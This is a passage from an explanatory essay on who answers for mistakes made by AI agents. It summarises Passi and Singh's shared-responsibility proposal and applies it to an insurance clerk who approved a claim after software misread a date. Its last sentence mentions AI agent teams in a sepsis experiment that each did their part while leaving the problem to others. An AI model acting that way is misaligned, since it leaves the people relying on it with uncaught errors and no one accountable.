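Passi and Singh conclude that the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them should share responsibility. Builders should let users trace each part of a result to the work behind it. Organisations should decide in advance who can stop an agent or demand a rerun, allow time for this work, and secure access to the relevant records when they buy the system. The proposal is based on limited fieldwork, but it assigns each task to somebody who can carry it out.

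### Who answers for the wrong date?

The claims office can divide responsibility in the same way. The insurer owes the customer a correct decision, however many steps or suppliers it uses, so the customer shouldn't have to work out which step or supplier failed. Inside the office, responsibility for the mistake depends on who knew about the problem and could have prevented it.

If the developer knew that the software often confused days and months and didn't disclose it, the developer bears much of the responsibility. If the office knew but designed a screen that showed only "no storm found", whoever approved the screen bears most of it. If the clerk saw both dates beside the receipt, had time to call the customer and signed anyway, she bears some of it.

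To apply this, the office has to record the clerk's signature and also the software's reading, the date the software rejected, the software's version, what appeared on the clerk's screen and how long she had. It also has to name someone who is responsible for the whole process and can change it. Otherwise each person can do their part properly and still leave the problem to somebody else, as the teams of AI agents did in the sepsis experiment.
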